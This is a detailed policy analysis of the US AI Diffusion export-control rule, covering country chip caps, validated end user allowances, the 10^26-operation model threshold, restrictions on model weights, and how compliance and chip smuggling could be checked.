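Every application had to include a purchase order, and licences would generally have lasted one year. These conditions would have made it harder for a company to reserve part of a national allowance for a project it might never build. Even so, a single buyer could have used up a country's whole allowance. Harithas puts the price of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, which one large cloud company could afford.

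The cap was the same for India as for Luxembourg. BIS argued that it would let companies in Tier 2 states develop any model short of the most advanced. This was reasonably accurate in early 2025. According to Harithas, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older, weaker chips, so the cap allowed more than double the computing power used for GPT-4.

The allowance might not have remained reasonable as chips improved. Harithas shows the number of chips allowed falling from 50,000 H100s to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s, and perhaps 6,400 chips of a 2027 design. The computing power allowed would stay the same, since 13,000 GB300s have the same TPP as 50,000 H100s, but the state would fall behind others as their computing power grew.

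BIS set the allowance for each national validated end user to follow the growth of the largest training clusters. That allowance was due to rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, while the country cap stayed flat. At the start of 2025 the cap was a quarter larger than one approved company's allowance, but by 2027 it would have been less than a sixth as large.

**National validated end users.** A company that passed BIS's security review could build in one named country, under a ceiling that rose on this schedule:

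| Period | Installed TPP allowed, in millions | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
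| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

BIS chose these numbers to keep an approved company about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size BIS expected the most advanced models to require. Each figure is the total a company could have installed by the date given, so adding the rows together would count the same chips more than once.

The ceiling applied to each company in each country. In answers to public questions, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that chips installed under this ceiling would not count against the country cap. Several approved companies could also operate in the same country, so three of them could have installed 960,000 H100s in Malaysia by 2027, nineteen times the country cap.

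The "country cap" applied only to companies that BIS had not vetted, and BIS wanted it to push them to apply for vetting. A Tier 2 state's total computing power had no fixed ceiling, but anything much above 50,000 chips depended on Washington approving the companies that would own them.

Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could apply to become **universal validated end users**, which let them build data centres almost anywhere outside Tier 3 under a single authorisation. They could place no more than 25% of the AI computing power they owned worldwide outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 state. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. These shares included computing power owned by a company's parents and subsidiaries.

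### Dividing a million chips

Suppose an American cloud company with universal status owns one million H100s. It can install at most 500,000 outside the United States. Of those, at most 250,000 can be outside Tier 1, and at most 70,000 in any single Tier 2 state. It could, for example, keep 500,000 in the United States and put 250,000 across Ireland and Japan, 70,000 each in India, Brazil and Malaysia, and 40,000 in Indonesia.

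In *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*, Brookings uses the same percentages and expects each company to place the maximum allowed computing power in about three Tier 2 states, probably large markets such as India and Brazil. It expects those markets to run short of computing power even so, while smaller ones compete for what is left.

Limits set as a percentage of a company's chips suited the largest companies. A cloud company with 200,000 chips could put only 14,000 of them in Malaysia. To put 40,000 there, it would have to own about 571,000 worldwide. Patel and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's plans for Malaysia would bring it up to the limit, and that Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in the country, was far over it. Harithas thought Oracle could comply by expanding quickly in Tier 1, but at considerable cost.

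It seems that Tier 1 companies could also avoid the 25% and 7% limits by applying for national status, because BIS applied those limits only to companies with universal status. If Oracle had sought national approval in Malaysia instead, it might have been allowed up to 320,000 H100s there by 2027. It would then have needed a separate approval for every other country where it wanted the same treatment.

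### What an arrangement between governments added

A Tier 2 government could assure the United States that it would protect advanced chips in line with US national security interests. If American officials accepted the assurances, BIS could raise the country's cap by up to 100%, to 1,580 million TPP or about 99,800 H100s. A company that wanted more than the ordinary cap allowed could start this process by giving BIS the contact details of the right officials in its host government.

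BIS did not publish a model agreement or a list of required laws. TechNode Global, a technology news site, reported that a state would also have to align its renewable energy goals with those of the United States, but the regulation mentions only the protection of chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a broader aim of working with foreign governments on security and trust standards so that the world's AI would run "on American rails".

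An arrangement doubled a state's cap, but its effect on whether companies could become national validated end users was probably the larger benefit. By 2027, one such approval allowed more than three times as much computing power as the doubled cap. BIS was inconsistent about whether companies needed an arrangement to qualify. In the main provision on applications, BIS wrote that the two governments "may" seek assurances before it approves a company. In the guidelines attached to the rule, it made companies from Tier 2 states eligible only if their government had an arrangement with the United States, so a cautious government would have assumed that it needed one.

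Either government could rescind the arrangement. BIS could then revoke the status of the national validated end users and, if it chose, stop universal ones from operating in that country. A private company that wanted to keep expanding its data centre would therefore have depended on relations between the two governments for its chips.

### Which states the limits would have constrained

Whether 50,000 chips is a tight limit depends on what a state was planning to build. Analysts measure data centres in megawatts of electrical capacity. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the chips allowed under the country cap would need a little over 60 megawatts, before cooling, and the 2027 allowance of one national validated end user would need about 400. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same allowances would need even less power.

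By that measure, the cap was small beside the largest projects. Harithas, drawing on SemiAnalysis data from early 2025, expected Malaysia to be the hardest hit. Forecasters expected its data centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, making it the world's third-largest host by 2026, behind the United States and China. Nearly half of the 2027 capacity would be suited to the most advanced AI chips. Filling that portion with H100s would take roughly 25 times the country cap.

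American cloud companies could not have filled the gap alone. Four companies the size of the one in the example above, each placing its full 7% in Malaysia, would have brought 280,000 chips, using about 350 megawatts. The rest would have needed several national approvals. Many of the developers had counted on Chinese tenants. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts by 2027. Harithas adds that even a short wait for approval could hurt a developer that had borrowed heavily to build halls for a particular generation of chips. That developer would be tempted to lease the building to an American company that already had universal status.

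Plans elsewhere in Tier 2 varied widely:

| State | Plans as of early 2025 | Likely effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| India | About 3,000 megawatts, and a separate proposal for a 3,000-megawatt campus in Gujarat | Severe, though American cloud companies were behind more of the capacity than in Malaysia |
| Brazil | A campus in São Paulo growing beyond 350 megawatts, and a proposed "AI City" of 4,750 | Severe if the larger project went ahead |
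| Indonesia | A campus that could grow to 500 megawatts | Significant for a single site |
| Singapore | A pledge of 300 additional megawatts | Limited, because electricity was already holding back growth |
| UAE | 406 megawatts from the developer G42/Khazna, with far larger plans after 2027 | Manageable at first if BIS approved a national company |

These are forecasts and announcements from the weeks around the rule's publication, and developers do not build everything they announce. The figures also cover all kinds of data centre, including many that would never hold a controlled chip. Patel and colleagues estimated that by 2027 purchases of AI chips would directly drive more than 5,000 megawatts of capacity across Tier 2, and thought that only part of it was at risk. They doubted that the rule would greatly reduce total chip shipments, and thought it more likely to move chips to Tier 1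 states and to American companies operating abroad. Harithas expected Australia, with about 3,000 megawatts planned, to gain the most from projects leaving Southeast Asia.

Most Tier 2 states were far below their limits. Only four had more than 1,000 megawatts of AI data centres planned, compared with nine of the 18 foreign members of Tier 1. Defenders of the rule could fairly argue that it would bind only a few countries. Harithas replies that telling a country it is unlikely to win is very different from forbidding it to try.

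The rule loosened restrictions on some Tier 2 states and tightened them on others, because they had faced different restrictions before. Since 2023, buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia had needed a licence for even one advanced chip. Under the rule, they could order 1,700 a year without a licence and could expect approval for more, up to the cap. Even if their governments ignored the rule's offer, these buyers would have had easier access to chips than before.

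Before the rule, Malaysia, Singapore, Poland and Switzerland faced no such requirement. BIS restricted their access, then offered to restore part of it if they met certain conditions. A government that declined to negotiate would have been worse off than if the rule had never existed, so the offer fails the test of consent that separates a bargain from pressure.

For Malaysia, some analysts paid more attention to the 7% limit than to the cap. After Washington said it would not enforce the rule, the research firm MIDF told investors that Google, Microsoft and Amazon might no longer be bound by the limit and could plan more AI capacity in the country, TechNode Global reported.

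## What the rule asked states and companies not to do

To install hundreds of thousands of chips in a Tier 2 state, a company had to become a validated end user and accept the 19 numbered paragraphs of Supplement No. 10 to part 748 of the export regulations. Most dealt with guards, staff checks, record-keeping and ties to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used paragraph 7 to limit what the company could develop and paragraph 8 to limit where it could keep the most advanced models.

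### The training limit

Under paragraph 7, a validated end user needed authorisation from BIS to train a controlled model anywhere outside Tier 1. It also needed authorisation to rent computing power to a company headquartered outside Tier 1 for training a controlled model, even if the chips were in Tier 1. A controlled model was, roughly, one with unpublished weights that took at least 10^26 (1 followed by 26 zeros) mathematical operations to train. The supplement contains no test for deciding when BIS would grant authorisation.

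The limit covered training "in whole or in part", so a company could not split a training run between Ireland and Brazil. It also bound the company's parents and subsidiaries, and it applied to every chip the company used, including those acquired outside the validated end user programme. An operator in Abu Dhabi, for example, could not have trained a controlled model on chips it bought in 2022. The UAE's promise not to enrich uranium is similarly broad, but that promise can outlast the nuclear agreement, whereas BIS did not specify what would happen to the training limit if a company gave up its validated end user status after installing its chips.

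The restriction on renting also applied inside the United States. If an Indian company had wanted to train a controlled model on a cluster in Virginia rented from an American cloud company with universal status, the cloud company would have needed BIS's permission, although no chips would have left the country. BIS also gave cloud companies in general a new "red flag", a warning sign that exporters are expected to look into. A provider that helped a company headquartered outside Tier 1 train a controlled model was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) warned that this could greatly expand the export regulations, because it could cover training services sold inside the United States to the American subsidiaries of foreign companies.

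The wording seems to have left a Tier 2 company one way to train a controlled model. With validated status in France and its own chips there, it would have been training inside Tier 1 without renting chips to anyone. The storage rules in paragraph 8 would still have barred it from moving the weights to its own data centre at home.

### Fine-tuning and running models

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on smaller and more specialised data, such as medical records or Swahili text. Paragraph 7 allowed validated end users to fine-tune a controlled model outside Tier 1 if the fine-tuning took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used to train the original.

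For an original model trained with 4×10^26 operations, the allowance would have been 0.25 × 4×10^26 = 1×10^26 operations. An operator in Brazil could therefore have used 10^26 operations to fine-tune that model, but not to train a new closed model from scratch in the same building. The allowance grew with the original model's training compute, so it would have been 2.5×10^25 operations for a model that only just crossed the threshold and 2.5×10^26 for one trained with 10^27.

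A quarter of the original training is far more than a company would normally need to adapt a model to a language or an industry, and it might have been enough to make the model considerably more capable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before. The change came in April 2024, roughly when leading developers began to concentrate on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks it attempts. Developers usually do this after the initial training. BIS did not define fine-tuning in paragraph 7, so an operator could have argued that a large reinforcement learning run qualified. It is also unclear whether several rounds of fine-tuning had to share one allowance, though the reference to the "original" model suggests that they did.

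Paragraph 7 allowed operators to run finished models. They could sell access to a model over a network, or rent out chips for customers to run their own models. BIS promised not to prohibit this unless it imposed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States. Few other parts of the rule held American and foreign data centres to the same standard.

### Where companies could store the weights

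Paragraph 8 allowed a validated end user to store a controlled model's weights at a facility in Tier 1. It could also store them at a facility in Tier 2 if a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Tier 1 owned or operated the facility, and the facility met BIS's main security standards by 15 January 2026.

This took back some of the freedom to run models, because a data centre cannot run a model without its weights. An American cloud company in Jakarta could have held the weights of a controlled model and sold Indonesian customers access to it. An Indonesian company with validated status could not have done the same at a facility it owned and operated, even with identical guards and software. It could have used the controlled model over a network like any other customer, or run open models and smaller closed ones on its own chips. Fine-tuning also requires the weights, so the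 fine-tuning allowance would mostly have helped Tier 1 companies working in Tier 2 states.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also required a licence for anyone, validated or not, to export controlled weights. Officials would presume denial if the recipient was headquartered outside Tier 1. BIS justified this strictness by the harm a single leak could do, because a terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

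A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended this control to models trained abroad on chips that US regulations covered, which in practice meant nearly all advanced chips. If an Indian company trained a controlled model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips, it would have needed American permission to send the weights to its own subsidiary in Brazil or to another company in India. The US government would probably have refused permission.

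### What counted as a controlled model

BIS added the weights of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations to its control list under export control number 4E091, with several exclusions. It used the amount of computation as a "reasonable proxy" for what a model can do, because research shows that more computation generally produces a better model if the architecture stays the same. Developers also set a computing budget before training, so they would usually know in advance whether a model would reach the threshold. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

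It chose 10^26 because controls on models below that level would have achieved little, since those models were already in data centres around the world and foreign developers offered them too. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the threshold was about double the computation used for the most advanced models of the time, so it would not have affected any existing model.

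BIS illustrated how to count operations using a simple network with N weights. Running one piece of data through the network takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2N operations. Working backwards to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6 × N × D operations. Engineers use the same formula to estimate how many operations it takes to train a language model, with D counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). A model with 500 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5×10^11) × (3×10^13) = 9×10^25 operations, just below the threshold. Another 10^25 operations of fine-tuning would make it a controlled model, because BIS counted all later training towards the total.

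BIS also counted some of the computation that went into data generated by other models. Developers often train a new model partly on the output of an older one, which can give a small model some of the abilities of a large one with little computation. If more than 10 per cent of the new model's training operations used unpublished data from a single older model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the older model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. A model trained with only 3×10^25 operations could therefore be controlled if it had learned from a model with unpublished weights trained with 10^26. If the older model's weights had been published, the new model would probably have stayed below the threshold.

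### How open models changed the threshold

The rule exempted models with published weights, whatever their size. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that, for now, the benefits of open models to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks.

A company could also train a published model further and keep the result closed. The result remained exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5×10^25 operations or 25 per cent of a reference figure, whichever was higher. (BIS gave the first number as 2×10^25 in its explanation of the rule, but 2.5×10^25 in the regulation itself.) If the published model had taken 9×10^25 operations, adding 2×10^25 would keep the result exempt, but adding 3×10^25 would make it controlled.

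Lawyers disagreed about what the 25 per cent referred to. BIS wrote that it meant 25 per cent of the training operations defined in "Note 2", but the entry for 4E091 has two notes numbered 2. One explains how to count training operations and the other concerns the most advanced open model. Perkins Coie read the figure as a share of total training operations, and National Law Review read it as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open model.

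The threshold could rise as open models improved. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. If matching the best open model took 3×10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would no longer need a licence. BIS reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. To give exporters certainty, it added that the threshold should not come back down as algorithms improved.

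In its explanation, BIS described this as an exemption for closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the regulation would not always have had that effect. If an open developer trained an excellent model with 5×10^25 operations and published the method, the threshold would stay at 10^26. A closed model trained with 1.5×10^26 operations would still be controlled, even if it performed worse than the open one.

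It is also unclear how the exemption for publication fitted with the training limit. BIS wrote at the end of Supplement No. 10 that nothing in the supplement applied to or prevented the intentional publication of weights. But if an operator in Brazil planned to publish a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, the model would have been controlled until the day of release, because its weights would still have been unpublished. If the plan to publish was enough to permit the training, the operator could have trained a model of any size as long as it then published the weights, which would have made them available to everyone, including the states BIS most wanted to keep them from.

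### Why limits on chips were not enough

The country cap alone would not have kept a Tier 2 developer below 10^26 operations. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that training uses 40 per cent of that speed:

- 50,000 chips × 989 trillion × 0.4 = about 2×10^19 operations a second
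- 10^26 ÷ (2×10^19) = about 5 million seconds, or 58 days

The same calculation for the other allowances gives these times:

| Allowance | H100s | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, one year's purchases | 1,700 | 1,720 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 40,000 | 73 |
| Country cap | 50,000 | 58 |
| Country cap, doubled by an arrangement between governments | 100,000 | 29 |
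| National validated end user, 2027 | 320,000 | 9 |

These times assume that one owner had all the chips and connected them into a single cluster. If several companies had shared the country cap, each would have needed longer. A developer that could train in 8-bit numbers might have halved the times.

BIS claimed that the country cap left room for any model short of the most advanced. That may have been true if "most advanced" meant the largest models that American companies were likely to train by 2027. But the cap also left room for models at the 10^26 threshold, which one well-organised buyer could have reached in a summer. Only the small-order exception kept a buyer well below that threshold. A validated end user had enough chips to train controlled models, and the main thing stopping it was its promise not to.

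### Buyers that were not validated end users

Supplement No. 10 bound only validated end users, and BIS asked much less of other Tier 2 buyers. A company using the small-order exception had to certify that it was within the annual limit and would not supply the chips for prohibited uses or to prohibited users, such as weapons programmes. It did not have to promise anything about training large models.

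A company buying under the country cap needed a licence, and officials were to presume approval until the cap was full. The rule imposed no training ban on licensed buyers, though BIS could have made one a condition of the licence.

| Buyer | Could it train a controlled model for itself? | Could it rent chips to others for such training? |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 company using the Tier 1 exception | Yes, in Tier 1 | Only to companies located and headquartered in Tier 1 |
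| Validated end user | Only in Tier 1, unless BIS authorised it elsewhere | Only in Tier 1 and to companies headquartered there, unless BIS authorised more |
| Tier 2 company with an ordinary licence | Yes, unless BIS added a condition to the licence | Yes, unless BIS added a condition to the licence |
| Tier 2 company using the small-order exception | Yes, but it would have had too few chips | Yes, but it would have had too few chips |

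A licensed Tier 2 company that trained a controlled model would have been free to use it at home. It would have needed a licence to send the model's weights abroad or give them to another company, unless it published them.

The rule therefore offered companies a real exchange, and they could still apply for chips if they declined it. A Malaysian data centre operator could apply for part of the country's 50,000 chips without expressly giving up large-scale training. If it accepted the training limit and other conditions, it could have up to 320,000 chips by 2027.

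### Security, China and development

The guidelines mix three demands that would have cost a company different things.

Many of the rule's paragraphs required operators to keep technology secure by protecting chips in transit, disposing of them safely, screening staff and guarding model weights. These duties cost money, but a company could meet them and still pursue any lawful line of business.

Other paragraphs required companies to side with the United States against China and the other Tier 3 states:

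- **Suppliers.** A company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or certain networking equipment from firms headquartered in Tier 3.
- **Investments.** It had to follow the US Treasury's rules on outbound investment, which restrict American investment in certain Chinese technology companies, as if it were American itself.
- **Partners.** It had to be free of ties to Tier 3 military and intelligence bodies, including joint research, and report joint ventures with any company headquartered in Tier 3.
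- **Owners.** It had to report nearly all Tier 3 shareholdings and debts. For companies listed on a Tier 1 stock exchange, BIS exempted investments below 1 per cent or $1 million, whichever was lower.
- **Staff.** It had to keep people who had worked for a Tier 3 government, military or intelligence service from entering its data centres unescorted. Former employees of Tier 3 companies needed extra vetting.

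Some of these terms also helped keep the chips secure. For example, a Chinese shareholder might have been able to influence who entered a data center. But a company could keep its American chips secure and still break the investment rules by funding a Chinese AI company. This demand could have been the most expensive of all for an operator in Malaysia or the UAE with Chinese customers and suppliers.

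Only paragraph 7, which limited training, asked companies not to develop something. A separate paragraph on human rights and military use restricted what customers did with the chips, but did not limit how advanced a model could be. Of the three demands, only the training limit makes the rule resemble an exchange of chip access for limits on AI development, and it takes up a small part of the text.

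The demand concerning China also lasted longest. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it also issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Morrison Foerster explain that the November 2026 repeal came with a new licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed states or Macau. BIS said this was meant to make it harder for such companies to train advanced models. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the new requirement did not target Indian or Brazilian companies training models for themselves.

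### Abstention or relocation

For an American company, the training limit mainly restricted where it could train its models. The company could sell AI services from a data centre in Brazil and train its next controlled model in Virginia or Ireland. This might have raised its costs if electricity was cheaper in Brazil, but the company could still have trained the model. Moving the work to a Tier 1 state would therefore have done little to slow AI development.

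A Tier 2 company had fewer alternatives. Once it had validated status, it could not train a controlled model at home or rent a large enough cluster from a validated operator or a company using the Tier 1 exception. It could in principle own chips in a Tier 1 state, but only with further American approval. For most such companies, the limit would have meant giving up training the most advanced closed models.

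States did not promise to give up anything comparable. A government that wanted a higher country cap had to assure Washington that it would protect advanced chips, but the rule did not require it to keep its laboratories from training controlled models. A ministry could in principle have trained such a model on chips from another source while a local company with validated status kept its own promise. The UAE's enrichment ban has no such gap because the state itself made the promise, which covers its whole territory.

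Paragraph 7 bound a validated end user's parent entities, so a sovereign wealth fund that owned a validated data centre company might have been covered. The fund's other AI companies might also have been covered if they counted as part of the same group. BIS did not explain whether a government itself could be a parent entity.

The United States did not limit its own development in return, so American developers could train models of any size at home. A 2023 executive order had required additional reporting from those that crossed the same 10^26 threshold, but it did not ban such training. The US government also did not promise to negotiate future limits on itself, unlike the nuclear powers in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It offered permission to buy chips, which buyers would still pay for, and its promise of equal treatment for running models. American cloud companies bore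 some of the cost, since they could no longer freely sell large-scale training to Tier 2 customers.

### The threshold after two years

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, which makes it easier to stay under a fixed threshold. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum essay, guesses that better algorithms account for around 60 or 80 per cent of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power and spending on data. If such improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.1×10^25 two years later, a ninth as many.

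The later model would have fallen outside both the training limit and the control on weights. A validated end user could have trained it in Malaysia, and an American developer could have sent its weights to an Indian company without the licence that 4E091 required. Its count of training operations might have been higher if it had been trained on the unpublished output of an older closed model. BIS could have lowered the threshold, but the only automatic adjustment in the rule raised it.

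Developers do not all get these savings at the same time. BIS had already noted that closed developers' unpublished methods let them get more from the same computing power. A new company in Brazil would probably have needed more operations than an established developer to produce an equally good model, so the threshold might have restrained it for longer. The leading American developers were best able to work around a limit on operations, but they could train larger models in Tier 1 anyway.

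Open models also weakened the limit. By late 2026 the strongest models with published weights were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. A Tier 2 company that had promised not to train a controlled model could have downloaded one of these and fine-tuned it with up to 2.5×10^25 operations of its own without breaking that promise. The company would therefore have given up less by accepting the limit than it or BIS could have expected in January 2025. The United States would also have got less in return for its chips, particularly if the company's customers came to rely on Chinese models.

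The Chinese models might have raised the threshold, depending on how many operations a developer using the best published methods would have needed to match them. If that number was below 10^26, the threshold would have stayed the same, even though the models anyone could download had improved.

The limits on chip numbers would probably have held up better. *My picture of the present in AI* points out that developing better algorithms depends partly on computing power for experiments, and BIS's count for 4E091 left out experiments that did not contribute to the finished model. A company with 1,700 chips could run far fewer of these experiments than one with 320,000, even if both could eventually train a good model below the threshold.

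## How compliance would have been checked

A hypothetical Malaysian company wants to install 40,000 H100s in a new data centre in early 2025. It has a few Chinese customers and some Huawei switches in its older buildings. An ordinary licence for that many chips would use up most of Malaysia's cap, so the company applies to become a national validated end user.

### Applying

The owner of the chips had to submit the application. If a different company ran them, that company needed its own approval. BIS also wanted written assurances from anyone else whose work the conditions affected, such as a contractor guarding the building, so an owner could not avoid a duty by outsourcing it.

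A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy would then review the application, and could visit the site before deciding. BIS aimed to decide on complete applications for universal status within 30 days, and promised not to impose conditions on those applicants beyond the ones in Supplement No. 10. It gave applicants for national status neither assurance. The Malaysian company could face extra requirements because of its location.

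Under the Federal Register text of October 2024, each statement in a company's application was a "continuing representation", which meant that it remained binding after approval and the company had to report any material change promptly. A company that sold a stake to a Chinese investor a year after approval without reporting it would be in breach, even though its application had been accurate.

### Owners, partners and equipment

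The ownership test came from the rules for American contractors that handle classified information. Officials would check whether China or another Tier 3 state could influence the company through its shareholders, lenders or senior managers. They would also consider its finances and any past unauthorised transfers of technology. An inspector could read share registers, loan agreements and board minutes, but the legal owner named in them may be holding the shares for someone else.

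The Bureau of Industry and Security's ban on Tier 3 military and intelligence ties also covered the company's staff in their professional capacities. An inspector can find the contracts and publications from a joint research agreement, but there is probably no record of an engineer's unpaid advice to a former colleague.

Equipment is much easier to check. The company had to stop depending on the Tier 3 chips and networking equipment, and on products that the US telecommunications regulator lists as security risks, including Huawei's. An inspector could open the racks and compare model numbers with invoices. It is harder to decide how much of a corporate group to inspect. The rule's paragraph on this begins by including parents and subsidiaries, so if the Malaysian company belonged to a group that also ran a mobile phone network, the group might have had to replace its Huawei equipment there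 too.

### Human rights

An applicant needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan for doing so. Once approved, it had to ensure that nobody used its American chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data.

An inspector could see who the customers were and whether the operator screened them. But an interior ministry might rent 500 chips to match faces in video footage. The same software can find a missing child or identify people at a protest, and the operator may have no lawful way to look at the ministry's data to see how it is using the software. BIS did not explain how an operator should decide whether surveillance was "arbitrary", or how much checking would be enough.

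### Securing the building and the weights

The security standard was FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for its own agencies. It draws on a long catalogue of controls for matters such as passwords, backups, access to rooms and responses to break-ins. BIS added physical requirements, including a server core without windows and either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

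An outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. The assessor needed FedRAMP accreditation and experience of taking a cloud provider through certification at the High level. This would have spared BIS much work, because a specialist would already have tested the locks, alarms and software. But the operator would presumably have hired and paid the assessor, as companies do with financial auditors.

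Operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet the requirements on baseline security, AI-specific security and staff vetting, so a newly approved company could have installed 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 without any certificates.

For controlled models, BIS required operators to keep the weights on dedicated machines and to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If a connection's normal rate was fast enough to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For weights that take up one terabyte, that threshold is roughly 63,000 bytes a second (10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds). A popular chatbot could easily send more text than that, so most commercial services would have needed the stricter interface.

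An inspector could test these limits by trying to send data out faster than they allowed. The limits mattered mainly to American cloud companies with data centres in Tier 2, since the Malaysian company could not store controlled weights at its own site.

### Following the chips

Each shipment needed a security plan agreed with the chip supplier. The operator had to use vetted carriers, record everyone who took custody, inspect the chips on arrival, and report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. An inspector could compare the supplier's serial numbers with the carrier's receipts and the inventory at the data centre.

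CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes a system that depends less on the buyer, which would help if the buyer were the smuggler. The government would certify distributors, and approved carriers would use digital shipping documents and report to BIS themselves.

After installation, the operator had to report on its chips twice a year, facility by facility, including any it had lost, broken, moved or resold. BIS drafted this requirement carelessly. Supplement No. 10 set deadlines of 1 February and 1 August, while the main regulation required a similar report on 15 January and 15 July. One clause of the supplement, read literally, required a count of installed chips only in Tier 1 countries, where BIS had least reason to worry. The next clause covered total computing power everywhere outside Tier 3, which would have provided most of the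 missing information.

Operators also had to keep records for five years, report their own breaches and cooperate when BIS audited their records and buildings. Audits are well suited to counting chips. With eight chips to a server, 40,000 H100s fill 5,000 servers. If a tenth of the servers were missing, an inspector who asked to see 50 of them, picked at random by serial number, would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding all 50 (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005).

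That calculation assumes the serial numbers are genuine. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025 cites a news investigation into smugglers who learned of a coming inspection, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and put the copies on other machines. Unannounced visits would make this harder, as would electronically verifying each chip's identity.

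### Looking for a training run

A perfect count would show that the chips were in Malaysia, but not whether anyone had used them to train a controlled model, which validated end users had promised not to do outside Tier 1.

A fifth of the company's 2027 allowance, 64,000 H100s, could perform 10^26 operations in about 46 days at 40 per cent of their advertised speed. The company could start after its February report and finish well before its August report, and both reports would list the same chips in the same building.

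To find the run, an inspector would need records of what the chips had been doing:

| Record | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Which customer used how many chips, and for how long | Jobs that the operator deleted, mislabelled or never logged |
| Customer list | Whether an AI developer was renting chips | The operator's own training, and customers acting for someone else |
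| Plans for computing use in the application | Whether actual use differed from what the company had told officials | A training run that fitted the plan's broad categories |
| Electricity and network data | Thousands of chips working together for weeks | The size of the model, and whether the run was permitted |

BIS required operators to keep logs of usage, including fine-tuning, but did not say how detailed the logs had to be. It did not require electricity or network data, though an auditor might have found some of it among the operator's other records.

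The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced a limit on training but removed the only routine reports about how data centres used their computing power. Three months earlier, BIS had required validated data centres to describe this use twice a year, including what each customer was doing. Under the new rule, they had to report only an inventory, delivery dates and, for national validated end users, a list of customers. BIS could still ask for the logs, but officials would first need a reason to ask, or a programme of random audits.

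Even with complete logs, there would be disputes about what counted as forbidden training. Reinforcement learning would be especially hard to recognise, because much of it consists of the model generating answers, as it does when serving customers. To distinguish permitted fine-tuning from forbidden training, an inspector would also need to know how many operations were used to train the original model, which its developer may never have published.

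A cooperative operator could settle most questions about its compliance by opening its code and job records to the inspector. An operator that wanted to hide something would be harder to check, and the outside security assessor would not help much. An assessor can confirm that a logging system exists and that outsiders cannot alter it, but nobody had asked assessors to add up the computing operations.

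### What smuggling reveals about enforcement

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so the best available evidence of how well compliance could have been checked is the United States' record of enforcing its ban on sending advanced chips to China. That ban should be easier to enforce than a limit on training, because an inspector can see that a chip is missing.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power and twice what one national validated end user could have installed by 2027.

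In one of the two methods it used to reach the figure, Epoch AI added up publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then reduced this total for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it for undetected cases. The adjustment for undetected cases has the larger effect. If investigators find 80 per cent of smuggled chips, the known number must be multiplied by 1.25, but if they find only 10 per cent, it must be multiplied by ten. Epoch AI chose a middle detection rate of about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which produced a median estimate of about 530,000.

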